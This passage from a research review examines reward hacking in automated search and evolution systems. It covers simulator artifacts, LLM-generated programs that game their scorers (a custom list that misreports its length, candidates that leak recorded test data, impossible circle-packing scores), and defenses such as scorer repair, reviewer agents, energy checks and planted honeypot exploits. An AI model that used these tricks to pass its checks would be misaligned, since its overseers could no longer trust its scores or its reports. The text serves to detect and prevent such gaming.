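Large errors can also be more likely when the true value is low, as when a learner abandons the task to use an exploit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form in which large errors are more likely when the true value is low, and selecting for a high score drives the true value to its minimum. In this example, unlike when the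 error is independent of the true value, a lighter tail in the error makes the true value fall faster, so the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome will be.

It is unknown whether simulators have heavy-tailed errors in this sense. Zhang and colleagues found that the best settings could score orders of magnitude higher than the worst, with a few simulated cheetahs far above the rest. The scores therefore have a long upper tail, but some of it reflects real differences in skill. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models for language models to score tens of thousands of sampled texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. None of these papers measures the tail of a physics engine's errors.

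### Why a second loop may not make things worse

Training a learner directly on the task's reward already encourages it to exploit the simulator. If an error in the simulator's contact physics makes a cheetah faster, a reward for speed encourages using that error at every step. Dharna and colleagues write that reward hacking often means optimising the objective exactly as specified. The hide-and-seek agents learned to push a ramp through a wall without any search over rewards.

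Direct training may even find such an exploit more efficiently than a search over objectives. The inner learner gets feedback after every step and can build on a small accidental gain, while the outer loop gets one number at the end of each run. Each of Metoyer's searches used about 1.4 billion steps across its 720 runs. A single learner given all those steps would have much longer to find a rare flaw and learn to exploit it well, although it might also settle early on a policy without exploits and stop exploring.

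Some searches missed available exploits, as backtracking missed the rolling gait. But a miss in a small search is weak evidence. If each run had a 5% chance of finding an exploit, 40 runs would all miss it about 13% of the time.

A changed reward can also steer learners away from a flaw, for example by penalising violent movements. But if exploiting the flaw raises the outer score, such a reward ranks lower, and the search discards it unless it improves the score enough in other ways.

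Two-level search has an advantage when the outer score measures success more accurately than the reward the learner trains on. Eureka ranks rewards by success at the task, so it would drop a reward that only taught a robot hand to hover near an object. Someone who trained directly on that reward would have no such check unless they measured success separately.

So the location of the flaw matters more than the number of loops. A second loop protects against a flaw confined to a candidate's own reward, but not against an error in a simulator that both loops use, because the exploit raises both the training reward and the outer score. If the flaw is only in the outer score, as with fixed test mazes or a short trial run, the second loop creates a problem that direct training would not have had.

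### One loop or two with equal compute

To show that searching over objectives makes exploits more likely than ordinary training does, a study would have to give both the same amount of computation and count the exploits each produces. No published study appears to have done this.

The nearest comparison is again by Oved and colleagues, who gave evolutionary search and independent sampling equal numbers of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. One evolved proposal used about as many tokens as six independent samples, mainly because its prompt included the program being edited and earlier attempts. After the researchers removed the exploits, evolution's advantage at equal tokens was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. However, both methods chose the best of many programs, and neither trained a learner on a candidate objective. The paper reports exploit counts only for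 the evolved programs, so it cannot show which method was more prone to exploits.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* gave random search over rewards the same training budget as its evolving search. Random search found a reward slightly better than the plain outcome reward, but its result was 2.7% below that of the evolving search. This experiment compares two ways of running an outer loop, as do Faust and colleagues' comparison of rewards with settings and the study by Eimer and colleagues, in which automatic tuning matched or beat grid search with less than a twelfth of its budget. Metoyer's comparison did include agents trained only on the task's reward, but it didn't account for the 1,560 runs used to find the searched rewards. These comparisons all measured performance, not how often learners exploited a flaw.

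The claim that two-level searches are more susceptible to exploits is therefore untested. A test could put a known flaw in a simulator and compare three uses of the same total number of steps: one very long run on the task's reward, 720 ordinary runs on that reward with the best one kept, and a search over 240 rewards with three seeds each. If the winner of the 720 ordinary runs exploited the flaw as often as the winner of the reward search, running many trials and keeping the best would be enough to explain the problem. If the reward search's winner exploited the flaw more often, and the chosen rewards kept leading new learners to it, that would be evidence that the search steers learners toward the flaw through the rewards it selects.

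## Detecting exploits and repairing the evaluation

Researchers often notice an exploit only after it has produced a search's top-scoring result, and then have to repair the scorer or the simulator and search again. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) describe several rounds of this in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They were searching for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same area of roof.

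Their search had no inner learner. Each candidate was a program that returned the corner coordinates of a set of triangular panels, and the outer score was the energy those panels would collect in one day. The candidates came from ERA, a tool that uses Google's Gemini models to write and optimise scientific code (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*). ERA reads an existing program and its results, then proposes a modified version.

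### Floating tiers and slivers

The simulator, which came from a 2012 study by Bernardi and colleagues, divides every panel into small cells. At six-minute intervals through a midsummer day in Boston, it traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun and checks whether another panel blocks it. It then adds up the power, including power from light reflected once off another panel.

The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel. In the best of them, panels floated unsupported near the top of the permitted space, and sunlight passed underneath to the panels below. Antigravity, a Google coding agent that the researchers used to examine the results, identified the problem and proposed a new rule for the scorer. The rule starts with the triangles that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any triangle that shares a corner with one already included. A design with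 triangles left over gets a heavy penalty.

The ray tracing was accurate here, since a floating panel would let light through underneath, but the simulator did not model gravity. The new rule does not add gravity and only tests whether a structure is connected, so a large roof attached to a wall by one corner would pass.

When the search ran again, its top-scoring designs exploited a numerical artifact. They contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer failed to register some of these surfaces as solid, so light passed through a panel that had already collected it, and the panels beneath collected it again. Brenner and colleagues say the repair included a penalty for overlapping panels, but they don't give its formula. Some designs also had panels outside the permitted box, where they avoided the shadows, so the scorer now gives zero to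 any design with a coordinate out of bounds.

After the repairs, the searches produced these designs:

| Design | Limit on panel area, relative to the footprint | Energy relative to a flat panel |
|---|---|---|
| High Table (search) | 3 times | 1.99 |
| Open Cube (human design, 2012) | 5 times | 2.24 |
| Open South Cavity (search) | 5 times | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle (search) | 20 times | 2.29 |

The High Table is the most convincing of these because it collects 89% as much energy as the Open Cube with 40% less panel. The Open South Cavity beats the Open Cube by only 2.9%. A margin that small would justify re-scoring both designs with smaller cells and shorter intervals, especially since the simulator had already failed to track thin surfaces. Brenner and colleagues do not report doing so.

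The paper interprets the Tilted Waffle as a sign of a physical limit, because it collects slightly less than the Open South Cavity despite a much larger area allowance. But an allowance of 20 times the footprint also permits designs that use only five times, so a thorough search should have done at least as well as the Open South Cavity. The shortfall may be due more to an incomplete search than to a physical limit.

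### Revising the score between searches

In the solar study, a human expert and Antigravity reviewed the winning candidates, decided which ones exploited the outer score, and revised that score before the next search. This review is in effect a third loop around the search, and it has its own weaknesses.

Reviewers notice designs that look impossible, but they might never notice one that looked like a sensible building and gained 3% from a shadowing error. The same coding agent reproduced the original simulator, helped to judge the designs and wrote the patches, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. The process stops when the reviewers can find nothing more to fix, which depends on how hard they look.

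*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated repair on coding-agent tasks in which a program checks the result. One language model attacked the checker and another repaired it, over several rounds. This worked better than collecting attacks first and making one repair. However, a stronger model that could read the checker's code exploited it in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3%.

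Before accepting a repair, they also check that it isn't too strict by confirming that known honest solutions still pass and that a fresh agent can still solve the task. The solar rule would benefit from such a test, because the rule would reject a panel that rests on the middle of another panel without sharing a corner.

*Janus* (2026) automates part of the third loop by evolving evaluators alongside the programs they score. It updates each evaluator's credit using a limited number of real evaluations. This should help when the evaluators are approximations that take little compute, but if the real evaluation has a flaw, evaluators that reproduce the flaw will earn credit for it.

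### What AlphaEvolve's users ran into

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Each experiment needed a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve could not change.

The program that redefined the length of a list shows why protecting the evaluation function was not enough. In Python, a program can define its own type of list and choose what length it reports. A scorer that uses this length to count the points in a solution will accept a false count, even though nobody has changed the scorer. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair for this type of problem, which is to run each candidate in a separate process and pass only the expected types of data to the scorer. This would probably have blocked the special list.

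A critique agent reviewed each experiment before it started. Its instructions listed exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen before, and it was good at catching the common ones. New exploits still appeared often during the searches. The agent checked the setup before the search began, so it could not have seen the special list, which AlphaEvolve invented later. One mathematician said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The study doesn't count how many exploits the critique agent caught or missed, and it acknowledges that evidence for its tools' effectiveness is limited.

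The mathematicians mostly dealt with exploits by running a short experiment, looking at the results, tightening the evaluation function and starting again. They usually looked at pictures of the solutions rather than the programs, because the programs could exceed 1,000 lines. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which came out of this work, treats designing a score that reflects the intended mathematics as the mathematician's job. That job now falls to more people because, according to InfoQ's *alphaevolve generally available* (2026), any Google Cloud customer can use AlphaEvolve, and customers write the evaluation function and run it on their own machines.

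Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives these operators a list of checks, including:

- Run the program twice on the same input. Different outputs suggest that its score depends on a lucky draw.
- Time it. A program that finishes in microseconds has probably stored the answer.
- Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model cannot see.
- If breaking a rule costs less than it gains, increase the penalty.
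- Use fixed random seeds during the search, then test the winners on data that the search has not used.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* adds that ordinary code should calculate the score, not a language model.

Another easy check is to score an answer already known to be right. If a wrong answer scores higher, the scorer needs repair before any search begins. On a signal-cleaning task, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the exact clean signal scored 0.727, while a program that returned just two data points scored 0.926 because nothing enforced the required length.

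### Reviewing candidates before they reproduce

An exploit does more damage in an evolutionary search if it becomes a parent. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system built to prevent this. After each candidate program is scored, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer, and flagged programs cannot become parents.

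The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps, maximizing the sum of their radii. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each version of the search twice with the same token budget. In some versions, the agents could consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best score with review | Best score without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
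| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without review, the stronger model's highest raw scores exceeded 10 billion. The last column leaves out every score above 3 because such scores are geometrically impossible. The circles' combined area cannot exceed the area of the square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88.

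Review never raised the best scores once the impossible ones were excluded, so those scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that review helped the stronger model. Review also used tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Each version was run only twice, so small differences mean little. On this problem, a single line of code rejecting scores above 3 would have removed the most blatant exploits without using any tokens. The reviewer would be more useful against a false score of 2.7, which no such limit can catch, but the study does not measure how often the reviewer was right. The reviewer was also the weaker of the two models, which may have made subtle exploits harder for it to recognise.

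### From programs to objectives

All of these systems search over programs or designs that the scorer can examine directly. In a search over objectives, the exploit may be in the trained policy, so a reviewer like Vesper's needs to see the policy's behaviour as well as the objective.

Some of the dangers are smaller when a search only adjusts numbers. Metoyer's twelve numbers, for example, could not redefine a list. Reward programs written by a language model might be able to if they run in the same process as the scorer, so it is worth running the two separately. Keeping suspicious candidates from becoming parents also makes sense in population-based training, where exploits spread by copying.

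The checks differ mainly in how much computation they need. Re-scoring a solar structure takes one simulation, whereas testing whether an objective is sound can require training several new learners. It therefore makes sense to run the less demanding checks on every candidate and retrain only for the finalists.

No single check covers every type of exploit, as some of the earlier cases show:

| Exploit | Likely to expose it | Likely to miss it |
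|---|---|---|
| Soft robots gaining energy from the floor | A shorter time step | New seeds |
| Landing force rolling over to zero | A limit based on momentum | New test landings |
| Networks relying on alternating food and poison | A random order | A second simulator with the same order |
| Robot pressing on an arm with 3 kilonewtons | A force limit | Watching a video |
| Floating solar tiers | Looking at the design | Finer ray tracing |
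| Reward that failed when agents could reset their needs | Adding the reset action during the search | New seeds |

### Fixed seeds and fresh seeds

Fixed seeds make a search reproducible. They also make comparisons fairer, because all candidates face the same mazes or pushes, and none wins by getting an easier set. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends fixed, seeded scenarios to make simulations reproducible. However, a search can learn anything that stays constant across thousands of evaluations.

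Farahbakhsh and colleagues found candidate programs exploiting the evaluation in a task that required them to distribute work before seeing the next batch of demand. Every evaluation replayed the same recorded demand in the same order. Candidates printed the demand they received, the system returned that output to the agent as feedback, and later candidates contained the recorded demand. The best score rose from 0.153 without the exploit to 0.201 with it. The researchers then stopped returning candidates' printed output to the agent.

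Objectives usually have no such direct channel, but selection can still fit them to the seeds. One remedy is to use the same seeds for all candidates in a generation, change the seeds for the next generation, and reserve a final set that the search never uses. Testing on the final set also corrects for the winner's curse, but not for a flaw that every seed shares.

*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a neater way to make a check both repeatable and unpredictable. Its check on matrix multiplication multiplies the result by a random test vector and compares the product with its expected value. Publishing the vector's seed lets anyone repeat the check, but someone who knows the vector beforehand can hide an error of any size by choosing one whose product with the vector is zero. The solution is to calculate the vector from the result, so nobody knows it until the result is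 final. An outer loop could similarly calculate its final test seeds from the winning objective's parameters.

### A second simulator or a shorter time step

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Joyjeet Singh (2026) used a second simulator to audit a learned one, a neural network that predicts how a robot will move and then continues from its own predictions. Singh rebuilt the network, trained three versions on recordings of the four-legged robot ANYmal D walking, and trained policies inside them. Singh then ran the policies in a MuJoCo model of the same robot.

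Policies that fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators fell in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. They had earned returns of 3.79 to 5.13 in their simulators. A policy trained in the original researchers' released simulator earned only 2.07 there, but fell in just 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. Ranking the policies by simulator return would therefore have selected one that always fell in MuJoCo.

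The recordings explain much of the failure. They contained 10,000 time steps and no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling. The failed policies had also moved into states far from any in the recordings, where the networks' prediction errors favoured the policies. Ordinary training on a fixed reward was enough to find these states, without an outer loop.

A second simulator can be wrong too, so Singh first tested it with the original researchers' walking policy, which fell in one of 80 episodes. The rebuilt policies therefore probably did not fail merely because the MuJoCo model was too difficult. The score used in the second simulator must also be sound. In a later comparison of nine simulators, the policies from the two most damaged ones stood still, never fell, and ranked third and fourth. Singh then introduced a score that gives standing still 0.069 and the original researchers'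 policy 0.942.

A learned simulator's accuracy on recordings was a poor guide to whether policies trained in it would walk. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the released simulator, and all of them predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one and eight steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. Running a trusted walking policy inside each simulator was a better guide, although all the copies came from the same original and the test may only have measured how much each had changed from it.

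For an ordinary physics engine, a shorter time step is a cheaper test than a second simulator. The earlier example of a weight that swings on a spring five times a second shows what to look for. Its false energy gain under Euler's method depends heavily on the step:

| Time step (seconds) | Energy after one second, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2.7 times |
| 0.0001 | 1.1 times |

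If a policy's advantage shrinks as the simulator's time step gets shorter, the advantage came from integration error. The policy should keep choosing actions at the same rate, or the test will also change how often it acts. Individual runs may still diverge because small differences in contact can grow, so average scores are a better comparison.

Some numerical artifacts are unrelated to time steps. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) reports a calculation in which floating-point logarithms gave a bound of 10,000 steps when the correct answer was 10,001. Exact arithmetic exposed the error. A more precise number type would also have exposed the braking force that rolled over to zero.

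### Energy, force and varied physics

Physics sets limits that no honest policy can exceed. For a robot, one such limit is an energy account over the whole episode:

$$E_{end} - E_{start} \le W_{motors} + W_{outside}$$

$E$ is the robot's mechanical energy, including energy from its height and any stored in springs. $W_{motors}$ and $W_{outside}$ are the work done by its motors and by outside pushes. Friction can only reduce the left side, so if the left side is larger than the right, the simulator has created energy, as it did for Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots. The cheetah's cartwheel would rightly pass this test if its motors supplied the energy.

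Momentum sets a similar limit for Feldt's landings. Stopping a 10-tonne aircraft moving at 60 metres per second within three seconds takes an average force of at least 200 kilonewtons, so a recorded force of zero must be wrong.

These checks need some tolerance for rounding error, and an exploit can stay within that tolerance. A gain too small to notice in one step can become large over 1,000 steps, so the account should cover the whole episode. Simple consistency checks can also fail to detect bad predictions. Singh tested whether the robot's joint angles changed as its joint speeds implied, but as a warning during a run, this test did no better than chance.

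A force limit rules out actions that may be physically possible in the simulator but are unacceptable, such as pressing on a patient with 3 kilonewtons. The designer has to choose such limits for motors, joints and people. If more force raises the score, a search will tend to settle just below the limit.

Varying friction, mass and similar properties, as DrEureka did to prepare policies for real robots, can also expose exploits that need exact conditions. A slightly heavier ramp might have stopped the hide-and-seek agents from pushing it through a wall. Random variation won't help when every version of the simulator has the same gap. For example, a simulator that lets solar panels float will do so at any refractive index. It is also best to keep some of the variation out of the search, since a long search may find an exploit that works across the whole range used in it.

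### Watching the winners

Looking at a picture or video of each winner takes a few minutes and is the best way to find exploits that nobody anticipated, such as floating panels or a robot that throws a package it should push. Viewers can miss problems that are hard to see, such as excessive force or a sliver less than a millimetre across, so they also need measurements. Viewing a few lower-ranked candidates helps to show whether strange behaviour is specific to the winners or common to every learner in that simulator.

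### Planting known exploits

A designer can also deliberately put an exploit into the environment and record which agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this with a layer of code between the agent and its task. In one example, the layer adds a hidden file containing the solution, and the system flags any agent that opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks. The designer defines exactly which action counts as an exploit, so detection is automatic and does not rely on a person or a language model, either of which could misinterpret what the agent did.

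A designer searching over objectives could plant a weak spot in a wall or a reset action like Metoyer's, then check the record to see which rewards lead learners to use it.

If the designer lowered the score of every objective whose learners use the planted exploit, the outer loop would select against that exploit. The search might then produce rewards that discourage only that exploit. To check for this, the designer needs to plant a second exploit that never affects the score and count how often learners trained on the winning reward use it.
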